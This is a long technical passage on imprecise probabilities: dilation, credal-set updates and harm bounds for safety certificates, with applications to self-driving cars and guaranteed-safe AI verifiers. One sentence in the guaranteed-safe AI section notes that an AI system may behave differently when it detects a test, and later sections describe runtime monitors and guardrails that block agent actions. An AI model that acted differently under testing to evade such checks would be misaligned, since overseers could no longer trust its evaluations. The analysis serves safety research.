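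Keeping the original probabilities also limits the influence of very improbable evidence. In the earlier example, the evidence B had probability 0.1 under P₂, and harm had probability 0.02 after it. Under P₃, B had probability one in a billion, and harm was certain after it. Suppose running the plant is worth 1, stopping it is worth 0, harm subtracts 20, and the plant runs normally if B does not occur. Under the generalized Bayes rule, continuing after B has a worst case of −19, so the operator stops. Under the infra-Bayesian update, continuing is worth 0.96 under P₂ and almost 1 under P₃, while stopping is worth 0.9 under P₂ and almost 1 under P₃. Continuing has the better worst case, so the operator continues.

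This makes sense as a policy chosen before anyone knew whether B would occur. It is less reassuring to a worker at the plant after B has occurred, because under P₃ the worker is still certain to be injured. The infra-Bayesian update ranks actions and does not directly give the probability of harm after B, so a certificate about that probability would need a separate calculation.

### Rebuilding the interval at each date

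Someone who dislikes a dilated interval might discard the old credal set and build a new one around the latest estimate. In *The Price of Relearning*, Yan (2026) studies how this practice can overturn earlier plans, even when every set is statistically reasonable.

In Yan's example, the probability of a good state is between 0.3 and 0.7. A favourable signal is four times as likely in the good state as in the bad one, so updating every probability in this range gives an interval of about 0.63 to 0.90. An analyst instead builds a new interval of 0.7 to 0.9 around the updated estimate of 0.8. A risky option pays 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and a safe option pays 0.3. The risky option's worst case is 0.26 with the updated interval and 0.4 with the rebuilt one. The analyst therefore takes the risky option, although the original plan was to take the safe one after this signal. Under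 the original range of probabilities, this change lowers the worst case by about 0.04.

The mismatch is hard to avoid if the rebuilt intervals are to narrow. Bayes' rule multiplies every member's odds by the same factor, so the ratio between the highest and lowest odds stays the same. In the example, this ratio is about 5.4 before and after the update, but only 3.9 for the rebuilt interval. Yan proves that, if evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can favour any of the possible states over the others, no method of rebuilding can start with real uncertainty, always agree with the updated set, and also eventually narrow to the truth.

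Yan does not conclude that rebuilding is wrong, since learning usually requires narrower intervals. But rebuilding an interval involves a new judgment about which distributions to include, and this judgment may reverse decisions made under the old set.

### Changing the decision rule

Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation leads people to refuse evidence only when combined with a decision rule, such as choosing by the worst case. Seidenfeld recommends giving up that rule instead of dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler also doubt that Good's principle is a general requirement of rationality.

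Their main alternative is *E-admissibility*, which permits an action if it is best under at least one member of the set. Before the first toss, the rule permits only buying the ticket, because buying gains 0.1 under every member. After either result, it permits both buying and refusing. It therefore never requires anyone to refuse the ticket, but it allows them to refuse every time and forgo the gain of 0.1.

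Pedersen and Wheeler say that a tie-breaker solves this problem if the person chooses the permitted action that is best according to the least informative distribution. For Walley's coins, that distribution makes the tosses independent, so the person buys the ticket after either result.

But it matters when the person selects the least informative distribution. Suppose an event has probability exactly 0.3, a fair coin has an unknown link to it, and a ticket on the event again costs 0.4. Before the toss, the ticket loses 0.1 on average, so nobody should buy it. After either result, the event's probability ranges from 0 to 0.6, and the least informative value in that range is 0.5. Someone who selects a new distribution after the toss would therefore buy the ticket whichever way the coin landed, and would do better not to look at the result.

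If the person chooses the distribution once, before the toss, and then updates it by Bayes' rule, the event keeps its probability of 0.3 and the problem disappears. The tie-breaker then amounts to using a single prior, to which Good's theorem already applies. The reply shows that dilation and Good's principle are compatible, but it helps little with a harm bound, which is a worst case by definition.

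### What people do in the laboratory

Shishkin and Ortoleva tested whether people behave as these theories predict. In February 2019, 91 Princeton undergraduates put a money value on a bet that paid $20 if a ball drawn from an urn had the colour they chose. The urn held 50 balls of each colour. The students then valued a similar bet after a message naming the colour of the drawn ball. A chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours determined whether the message was true or false, and the students did not know how many chips there were of each colour.

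If the probability of a true message lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a message of either "red" or "blue" changes the probability of red from exactly 1/2 to that same range. People who dislike unknown probabilities should therefore value the bet less after either message, and people who like them should value it more. As with White's painted coin, the maximum-likelihood update gives the same result as the generalized Bayes rule.

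Shishkin and Ortoleva classified the students by comparing how much they valued bets on the 50–50 urn and on an urn of unknown composition. The table shows how the message affected the value that the 89 students in the analysis placed on the 50–50 bet.

| Attitude to unknown probabilities | Students | Value fell | No change | Value rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
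| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Most of the averse students did not react to the message, contrary to the prediction. Just over half of them also gave the message a value of zero when they could pay to receive or avoid it, and 37 percent gave it a negative value. The students who liked unknown probabilities behaved more as predicted, with a median increase of $1, but most would not pay for the message. The journal version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023), reports the same main result.

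Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that the averse students may have followed a rule like Hanany and Klibanoff's, or ignored a message that could only make them more uncertain. The students did not ignore messages in general. When the urn's composition was also unknown, 34 percent of the averse group valued the bet more after the message and 17 percent valued it less. The experiment cannot show whether they followed a deliberate plan or just ignored an unhelpful message. The result for the students who liked unknown probabilities is less secure, because there were only 17 of them and the same answer about the 50–50 urn was used in both classifying them and measuring their reaction.

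In *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, Wada and Kato (2024) also failed to find the predicted fall in value. They asked 66 students in Japan to price bets on an urn of unknown composition, then to price them again while imagining that someone had drawn a blue or a white ball and put it back. Students who had priced bets on the unknown urn lower than bets on a 50–50 urn tended to raise their price after the imagined draw.

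This is weaker evidence against dilation. Drawing a blue ball is a reason to think the urn contains more blue balls, and 36 of the 66 students gave different prices after blue and after white. The original price of the unknown urn also affects both sides of the comparison, so a student who happened to set it too low would seem to dislike unknown probabilities and then to raise their price after the draw, even if the draw had no effect on them.

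## What a growing test record does to bounds on a failure rate

In many of the earlier examples of dilation, nobody knew how the evidence was related to the harm. In a long series of similar tests, by contrast, engineers know that a failure is evidence of a higher failure rate and a success is evidence of a lower one, even though they may not know the rate itself. Their credal set then consists of many priors over the failure rate, all paired with the same likelihood function. The bound on the probability of failure usually falls as successful tests accumulate, though there are some surprising exceptions.

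### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley introduced the best-known set of this kind, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, in 1996. Suppose each trial either succeeds or fails. Every prior in the set has two parameters: *t*, the probability of failure on the first trial, and *s*, which controls how much data it takes to outweigh the prior. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial fails is

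$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as *s* extra trials, a fraction *t* of which failed. The model fixes *s*, usually at 1 or 2, and lets *t* take any value strictly between 0 and 1. The interval for the probability of failure on the next trial then runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). If there have been no failures, it runs from 0 to s/(n + s). The table gives some examples for s = 2.

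| Test record | Interval for a failure on the next trial |
|---|---|
| No trials | 0 to 1 |
| 1 success | 0 to 0.667 |
| 1,998 successes | 0 to 0.001 |
| 1,998 successes, then 1 failure | 0.0005 to 0.0015 |
| The same, then 999 more successes | 0.0003 to 0.001 |

The width of the interval is s/(n + s), which depends only on the number of trials. Every trial narrows the interval, whatever its result, so no trial can dilate the probability of failure on the next one.

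The first trial even causes contraction, narrowing the interval from [0, 1] to [0, 2/3] after a success or [1/3, 1] after a failure. The generalized Bayes rule cannot produce contraction when every outcome has positive lower probability. Here, success and failure both start with lower probability zero, because *t* can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains why statisticians want a set of priors that starts with the vacuous interval. Someone who knows nothing should have no reason to favour one outcome over another, and the probability of an event should not depend on how finely the alternatives are divided. Walley proved that only the vacuous interval meets both requirements. But nothing can be learned by updating a completely vacuous set, so Walley proposed *near-ignorance*,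 which uses a set of priors that is vacuous about some questions, such as whether the next trial will fail, but not about all.

The imprecise Dirichlet model learns from past trials because it assumes from the start that future ones will probably be similar. With s = 2, the probability that the first trial fails and the second succeeds is at most 1/6. If the set allowed every prior over the failure rate, this probability could be as high as 1/4.

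A bound of 0.001 on the probability that the next trial fails does not guarantee that the failure rate is below 0.001, because the bound averages over many possible rates. After 1,998 successes, the lower probability that the rate is at most 0.001 is about 0.59. A certificate therefore has to specify whether it limits the probability of failure on the next trial or gives a level of confidence about the rate.

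### Why successes usually cannot raise the bound

The harm bound falls after a success for a reason that applies to many other sets of priors. Suppose that, under every prior in the set, the trials are independent given a fixed failure rate *q*. A success then multiplies the prior weight on each value of *q* by 1 − *q*, which shifts weight from high failure rates to low ones. Under every prior, the probability that the next trial fails therefore falls or stays the same, and confidence that *q* is below a given limit rises or stays the same, so the upper probability of failure cannot rise.

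Since no member makes a failure more likely after a success, the theorems on correlation also rule out strict dilation. They do not rule it out for every statement about the rate. In Wasserman and Seidenfeld's example of an expert with ten ranges for a success rate, one trial dilated the probability that the rate lay between 0.4 and 0.5. A success is evidence against both very high and very low success rates, so it can raise or lower the probability of a range in the middle.

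A growing test record may also leave the bound unchanged. Suppose engineers say that the failure rate is between 0.001 and 0.01 and allow every prior over that range. One of these priors assigns probability 1 to a rate of exactly 0.01, and no number of successes will change it, so the upper bound on the probability of harm stays at 0.01.

### How a tiny recording error can stop learning

Piatti and colleagues found that near-ignorant priors can fail in a similar way when observations are imperfect. They distinguish a *latent* variable, such as a patient's true health, from a *manifest* one, such as a test result. Even a direct observation is manifest, because the observer can make a mistake.

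Suppose the test equipment records one in a million failures as a success. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, priors with *t* very close to 1 put almost all their probability on the system failing every time. A single success would rule out that hypothesis if the records were perfect, but this equipment might have missed every failure. If the system always fails, the probability of recording 1,998 successes in a row is 10<sup>−11,988</sup>. Because this is positive, some priors in the set put enough probability on constant failure to outweigh it. The harm bound therefore stays at 1, however many successes are recorded.

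A Bayesian with a single reasonable prior could ignore such a small error, but with a near-ignorant set of priors, the error raises the bound from 0.001 to 1.

The extreme priors that cause the problem also make the interval vacuous at the start, so removing them means giving up near-ignorance. For example, engineers could exclude values of *t* above 0.9. The harm bound would then start at 0.9 and drop to about 0.0009 after 1,998 recorded successes, even with the recording error. Piatti and colleagues likewise suggest developing models whose assumptions are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. Giving up near-ignorance seems a small loss for a safety certificate, since few engineers would test a system that they thought might fail every time.

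### Widening as a warning

An interval that narrows after every trial also has a drawback, because it narrows even when the data contradict what the engineers expected. Statisticians call this contradiction *prior–data conflict*. In 2009, Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin studied models that widen the interval when it occurs.

These models allow both the strength of the prior and its expected value to vary. Suppose engineers expect between 1 and 2 percent of trials to fail. In one model, this expectation always counts as much as 200 trials. In another, it can count as much as any number of trials from 10 to 200. The table shows the intervals for the probability of failure on the next trial after 100 trials.

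| Failures in 100 trials | Prior worth 200 trials | Prior worth 10 to 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 to 0.013 | 0.001 to 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.010 to 0.017 | 0.010 to 0.017 |
| 30 | 0.107 to 0.113 | 0.107 to 0.275 |

With 30 failures, the fixed-strength model gives a narrow interval around 0.11, which is far from both the engineers' expectation of at most 0.02 and the observed failure rate of 0.30. The other model gives a wide interval because the estimate now depends heavily on how much weight the original expectation should get.

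This widening occurs only when the data are surprising, so it is not dilation. A record with one failure narrows the interval from its original width of 0.01. A record with no failures widens it slightly, but only by lowering the bottom end. The upper bound on the probability of harm still falls from 0.02 to 0.013.

### Agreement in the long run

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions says that people who share evidence almost surely come to agree about all future events if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. In 1990, Schervish and Seidenfeld extended this to sets made up of finitely many distributions that meet this condition and their mixtures.

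The condition can easily fail. Suppose one engineer thinks the failure rate is either exactly 0.01 or exactly 0.02, and another has a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 1. If the true rate is 0.01, both will eventually put the probability of failure on the next trial near 0.01. But the first engineer will become almost certain that the long-run failure rate is exactly 0.01, while the second will always give that statement probability zero.

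A contamination set of priors contains disagreements of this kind, because its unknown part can be a prior that is certain of a single rate. With an ordinary prior, statisticians usually report a region around the observed failure rate that contains the true rate with probability 95 percent. The width of this region is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed that under the contamination set, the region's lower probability tends to 0 as *n* grows.

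To see why, scale the likelihood so that its highest value is 1. Let *m* be the average likelihood under the reference prior, and let *m<sub>C</sub>* be the part of that average from inside the region C. The most damaging contamination puts all its weight just outside the region, where the likelihood is *L*. The lower probability of C is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_C}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon L}$$

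As *n* grows, the likelihood becomes a narrow peak with less of the reference prior's weight under it, so both *m* and *m<sub>C</sub>* shrink like 1/√n. But the edge of the usual region is always the same number of standard errors from the peak, so *L* stays the same and the contamination eventually dominates.

With a somewhat wider region, whose width is a large enough multiple of √(log n / n), *L* shrinks faster than *m* and the lower probability tends to 1. The table compares the two kinds of region when half of all trials fail, the reference prior is uniform and ε = 0.01.

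| Trials | Usual region | Its lower probability | Wider region | Its lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.0098 | 0.85 | ±0.021 | above 0.999 |
| 1 million | ±0.00098 | 0.44 | ±0.0026 | above 0.999 |
| 100 million | ±0.000098 | 0.07 | ±0.0003 | above 0.999 |

The set as a whole still converges on the failure rate, because the wider region also shrinks towards a point. The usual region becomes doubtful only because it shrinks slightly too fast.

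The harm bound improves too. With the same reference prior and ε, the upper probability of a failure on the next trial falls from 0.505 before testing to about 0.001 after 1,998 successes. The reference prior alone would give 0.0005. After a million successes, the bound is about 6.5 times the reference figure, but both are tiny. In the earlier contamination example, no inconclusive test could bring the harm bound down to 0.01, because the unknown part could include any hazard. In this example, only the prior is in doubt, and the failure rate is constant across trials under every prior in the set.

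### When repeated updates settle down

In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask when repeated updating leads to a credal set that no longer changes, called a *fixed point* of the update. They prove that any continuous update has at least one fixed point if the space of possible states is compact (a technical condition).

The existence of a fixed point shows little about learning, because other sets need not move towards it. If every possible failure rate gives the evidence a positive probability, the set of all priors is a fixed point under Bayes' rule, and so is a set whose only prior puts all its probability on a single rate.

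Bayes' rule also doesn't reduce one measure of the disagreement between two priors, which would guarantee convergence if it did. The measure is the largest ratio of their densities at any possible failure rate, divided by the smallest. Updating both priors on the same evidence multiplies all the ratios by the same number, so the measure never falls. For the same reason, density ratio sets kept their factor of k² between upper and lower odds. Predictions can still converge, because a long record rules out most failure rates in practice, and the ratio may hardly vary over the few that remain.

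Other kinds of update do make different sets of probabilities converge. Suppose a working machine breaks down on any given day with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and a broken one is working again the next day with probability 0.5. If nobody knows the machine's condition today, the bounds on the probability that it is broken start at 0 and 1. Tomorrow they are 0.01 and 0.5, and after several days they settle at about 0.02 and 0.04. Any other starting bounds settle at the same values, even though nobody inspects the machine, because breakdowns and repairs gradually make its original condition irrelevant. Caprio and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for systems that change continuously over time.

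They also give a condition that does not require disagreements to shrink. Suppose an update is continuous, turns larger sets into larger sets, and never leaves the range between some smallest set and some largest set. Repeating the update from those two sets leads to the smallest and largest fixed points in the range. If these are the same, every starting set in the range converges to that fixed point. When the update changes with each new piece of evidence, a similar argument can confine the credal set between two limits, but the set need not settle. To use these results, engineers still have to find a range that their updates never leave, and Bayes' rule does not supply one.

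### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers have developed their own method for working with sets of priors, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. It has four steps:

1. An assessor states a few beliefs that the available evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design goal.
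2. The credal set consists of every prior that agrees with those beliefs.
3. Bayes' rule updates each prior on the test record.
4. The assessor reports the lowest updated probability that the failure rate is at or below a required limit.

This is the generalized Bayes rule applied to the claim that the car is safe enough. The reported confidence is the claim's lower probability.

Suppose the assessor has confidence *c* that the failure rate is at most *g*, the design goal, and wants to show that it is at most *b*, a less demanding limit. The car then completes *n* miles without a failure. To make the claim look as weak as possible, a prior should put the weight *c* exactly at *g*, since that is the acceptable rate that makes a clean record least likely. It should put the remaining weight just above *b*, where the rate is too high but a clean record is still as likely as possible. The lowest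 confidence is therefore

$$\frac{c(1-g)^n}{c(1-g)^n+(1-c)(1-b)^n}$$

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues consider a car designed for a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets that goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million. A standard statistical test that uses no prior requires 275 million.

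No amount of driving can show that the failure rate is below the design goal, because the prior weight might lie exactly at the goal. To show that, the assessor would need evidence for a stronger belief about rates below the goal.

The same credal set also gives an upper bound on the probability of harm in the next mile. Before testing, the bound is about 0.1, since a prior may put 10 percent of its weight on a car that always has a fatal accident. After 69 million clean miles, it is about 7 in 10 billion. The prior that gives this bound differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior for one question to answer another gives a result that is too optimistic.

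In this method, a single failure greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. For a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles and 90 percent prior confidence in the design goal, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a fatality, or 3.9 billion miles if one occurs. After a fatality, the worst prior puts its 90 percent weight on the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, one fatality in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. A fatality would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the claim that the car is safe.

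### Failure records with missing details

If the worst prior can make a failure impossible for every acceptable system, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show how easily this can happen in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It can err by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by not intervening when it should (a missed danger).

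Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor's total error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and certain that it is at least 1 in 100,000. The assessor wants to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The monitor then makes one error in 10,000 decisions. If the record does not give the type of error, the lowest confidence in the claim is about 99.9 percent.

Now suppose the assessor learns that the error was a false alarm. The credal set includes a prior under which acceptable monitors never raise false alarms. Under that prior, a monitor that raised one cannot be acceptable, so the lowest confidence that the monitor is acceptable falls to 0. The same happens if the error was a missed danger, because the set also includes a prior under which acceptable monitors never miss dangers. In both cases, the lowest confidence stays at 0 however many correct decisions follow.

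Learning the type of error therefore dilates the bounds on the claim's probability. The lower probability falls from 0.999 to 0 whichever type it was. The upper probability stays at 1, because the set also includes priors under which every unacceptable monitor always fails and so could not have produced this record.

Salako and Muhammad call the analysis without error types dangerously optimistic. If the types are unknown, they recommend calculating the lowest confidence for every possible combination of types and using the smallest. This amounts to adopting the dilated bound in advance, as White's use of the Reflection Principle would require. It is cautious, but 99.9 percent is already the lowest confidence that any prior in the set gives on the coarser record, and the two zeros come from incompatible priors.

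Knowing more about each type of error is a more useful remedy. If the assessor can establish that false alarms and missed dangers each have a rate of at least one in a million, the lowest confidence in the example is about 98.7 percent after either type of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's own examples, such minimum rates allow confidence to recover, but only after about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as in the analysis without error types.

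Getting the types right can be difficult in practice. If a monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to decide whether it was a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in these judgments.

### Good results from another setting

Developers often want to reuse test results after a car moves to a new city or receives new software. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles without a fatality in city B, and at 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million.

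More success in city A can increase the testing needed in city B. At first, clean miles in A suggest that the car is safe in both places. But an extremely long clean record is also evidence that A is unusually easy and B is not. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Their assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure rate per driving scenario is at most 0.0001 in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. They report that, after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor's lowest possible confidence that the summer rate is at most 0.001 is 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 scenarios replace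 about 120 summer ones.

These figures seem too high for a worst case. The following prior meets all the stated conditions:

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0 | just above 0.001 | 0.1 |
| just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 0.1 |

Under this prior, confidence is only 0.827 without the winter evidence and 0.847 with it, a smaller gain than in the published figures.

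The improvement also reverses if the winter record gets much longer. Under the same prior, confidence peaks at about 0.86 after roughly 2,000 clean winter scenarios and falls to about 0.76 after 10,000. A clean record of 10,000 scenarios is rather unlikely even at a failure rate of 0.0001, whereas it is certain for the car in the third row of the table, which never fails in winter but is not safe enough in summer.

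### When success is a bad sign

Good results can reduce confidence even when nothing changes between tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that test runs are independent. In their model, a failure may make another failure on the next run more or less likely. At one extreme, every run has the same result as the first.

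Suppose an assessor is 75 percent confident that software fails in at most 1 run in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the runs are positively correlated, and otherwise treats them as independent. The table shows the lowest confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound after a series of successful runs. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75 percent confident that the software has no faults.

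| Successful runs | Confidence if the goal is 1 in 100,000 | Confidence if the goal is no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 10,000 | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | 33.6% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 98.7% |

In the middle column, confidence rises at first because the successes count against software with frequent, independent failures. But good software with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500,000 runs without a failure. Perfectly correlated runs would all succeed if the first one did, so a long record increasingly favours perfect correlation. That does not show that the software is safe, because the test cases may all have been easy, or the equipment that checks the results may not have been detecting failures.

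The decline in the last column never happens, because faultless software would explain a clean record just as well as perfectly correlated runs would. More successes cannot distinguish between the two, so confidence levels off below 100 percent.

A Bayesian who started with only the worst prior would also lose confidence, so the decline does not depend on using a set of priors. Under that prior, a failure after 500,000 successes would raise confidence in the claim to almost 100 percent, because it would rule out perfect correlation. The worst prior changes once a failure has occurred, but Salako and Zhao find that the lowest confidence can then grow towards 100 percent with further successes. This growth can take far more testing, and it does not happen if the assessor's original doubts about independence were too strong.

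Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall for their driving monitor. The more confident the assessor is that the monitor's decisions are independent, the longer confidence in the monitor rises before it falls. More tests of the same kind cannot prevent the fall, but engineers can investigate the explanations that cause it. For example, they can feed known failures to the checking equipment to see whether it detects them.

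## Recomputing a harm certificate as observations arrive

Successful tests usually lower a harm bound because engineers know how the results relate to the failure rate. But a system in use also produces logs, sensor readings and messages, and engineers may have no idea how these relate to harm. If they recompute the bound whenever such data arrive, dilation can push it above the certificate's threshold even though nothing has gone wrong.

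### Guaranteed-safe AI

Aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet strict safety standards before anyone may operate them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict. They think testing alone is not enough, because testers may miss serious failures and an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. They propose *guaranteed-safe AI*, which has three components:

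- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* calculates how well the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The verifier may produce a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions, which may be a credal set. If the specification limits the probability of harm, each distribution gives one such probability, and the highest is the harm bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets to represent human behaviour, because they doubt that a model of it could be both accurate and easy to understand. The world model would list the ways people might behave, and the verifier would check the specification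 for each.

They also give a simple way to allow for a faulty world model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most 0.01 at each step. The system then stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90. This bound covers the whole run and does not depend on observations made during it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, so that a self-driving car, for example, could switch to a backup system if they don't. But a monitor's readings are evidence, and updating a credal set on them can widen its bounds on the probability of harm.

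### Harm bounds from a posterior over theories

As in their committee example, Bengio and colleagues use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that remains plausible. The verifier identifies these theories by updating a single prior as data arrive.

If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, the verifier can eventually bound the probability of harm using a single theory. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true probability. But the result does not specify how many observations are enough, so the verifier cannot tell when the bound becomes valid.

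For other kinds of data, they prove a bound that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses *Ville's inequality*, which says that if a quantity starts at *x*, is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches *y* is at most x/y. Suppose a share costs $1 and its price never rises on average. If it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, buying it and waiting to sell at $20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible with such a price.

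Bengio and colleagues apply this to 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability, which never rises on average when the data come from that theory. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. For example, if the prior is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 0.01.

The verifier can use this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the probability that the verifier always keeps the true theory is at least 1 − δ. But α is hard to choose without knowing which theory is true. A smaller α is safer, but the verifier then keeps more theories, which can make the harm bound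 very high.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and an explosion ended the game if the reward exceeded a limit. The guardrail rejected any action whose harm bound was above a threshold. It rejected almost every action when α was near 0 and few when α was near 1, where explosions were frequent.

At a threshold of 0.1, explosions were frequent even when the guardrail used the true theory. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 93 percent. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore much weaker than the same limit on the risk of a whole deployment.

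### What has followed

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that approximates a single posterior distribution. It blocks an answer if the log-odds of harm differ too much between giving the answer and withholding it. Dilation cannot occur with only one distribution. But the safety argument is relative to that distribution, so it does not cover a hazard that the training data fail to reveal. Observations made after training do not update the system and can only be added to a larger dataset for a later training run.

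Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use a set of distributions to calculate an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent will violate a security policy. Their monitor checks this bound against a threshold before each action. In one example, an agent wants to send out text based on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first contains confidential information and 0.25 that the second does. Both probabilities are below the threshold of 0.5, but the probability that at least one message is confidential could be as high as 0.70, so the monitor should block the action. If the engineers knew that the messages' confidentiality was positively correlated, the upper bound would fall to about 0.59.

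The British research agency ARIA has funded work on guaranteed-safe AI since 2024. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It had hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement now seemed less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct.

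Imprecise probabilities are still among the programme's goals. Ammann also wants teams to update their guarantees as they learn more and to check incoming observations against the mathematical model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) similarly proposes agents that improve their world models through experience while keeping guarantees during operation. Dilation becomes a practical problem if such guarantees rely on credal sets.

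### A certificate that three coin tosses overturn

Suppose a risk model gives a probability of 0.001 that a deployment will injure someone. To allow for hazards outside the model, the engineers use a contamination set with ε = 0.01 that covers harm and everything in the system's log. Their certificate has a threshold of 0.05. Before any harm can occur, the system logs ten random bits, which are fair and independent of harm according to the risk model.

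After *n* bits, the generalized Bayes rule gives the harm bound

$$\overline{P}(H\mid n\text{ bits})=\frac{0.99\times 0.001\times 2^{-n}+0.01}{0.99\times 2^{-n}+0.01}$$

| Bits observed | Harm bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.912 |

Whatever its value, each bit halves the modelled part and can leave the unmodelled 0.01 unchanged, as with the single coin toss earlier.

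The engineers can work out this table before signing the certificate, so they already know that the third bit will force them to revoke it, whether that bit is 0 or 1. If revocation means shutting the system down, they have in effect decided at signing that the system will never run past the third bit.

The probability of harm stays at 0.011, however, if an engineer uses a single prior that spreads the 1 percent evenly over 1,024 possible hazards, one for each sequence of ten bits. Each hazard always produces its own sequence and then causes harm. As the bits arrive, they rule out some hazards and make the remaining ones more likely, so the total doesn't change.

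The 2024 bound from Bengio and colleagues depends on α in this example. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.04, it stays at 0.001, but the guarantee applies only if the risk model is right. To cover the 1,024 hazards as well, α would have to be below about 1 in 2 million, which would make the bound 1 from the start.

### What remains true after the bits arrive

Although the recomputed bound rises to 0.91, no member of the credal set gives harm a probability above 0.011 for the deployment as a whole. By the law of total probability, each member's prior probability of harm is the average of its updated ones. The same holds for any plan that specifies in advance what operators will do after each result. If the plan calls for action *aᵢ* after result *Bᵢ*, then

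$$P(H\text{ under the plan})=\sum_i P(B_i)\,P(H\mid B_i,\ a_i)$$

The highest value of this sum across the credal set is a *plan-level* harm bound. It is 0.011 for the plan of running the system whatever the bits are. The recomputed figures are *outcome-level* bounds, which apply only to deployments with particular bits. If many plants follow the plan and the credal set is right, at most about 1.1 percent of them will have an accident in the long run. But the owner of a plant that logged 000 cannot conclude that its own risk is at most 1.1 percent.

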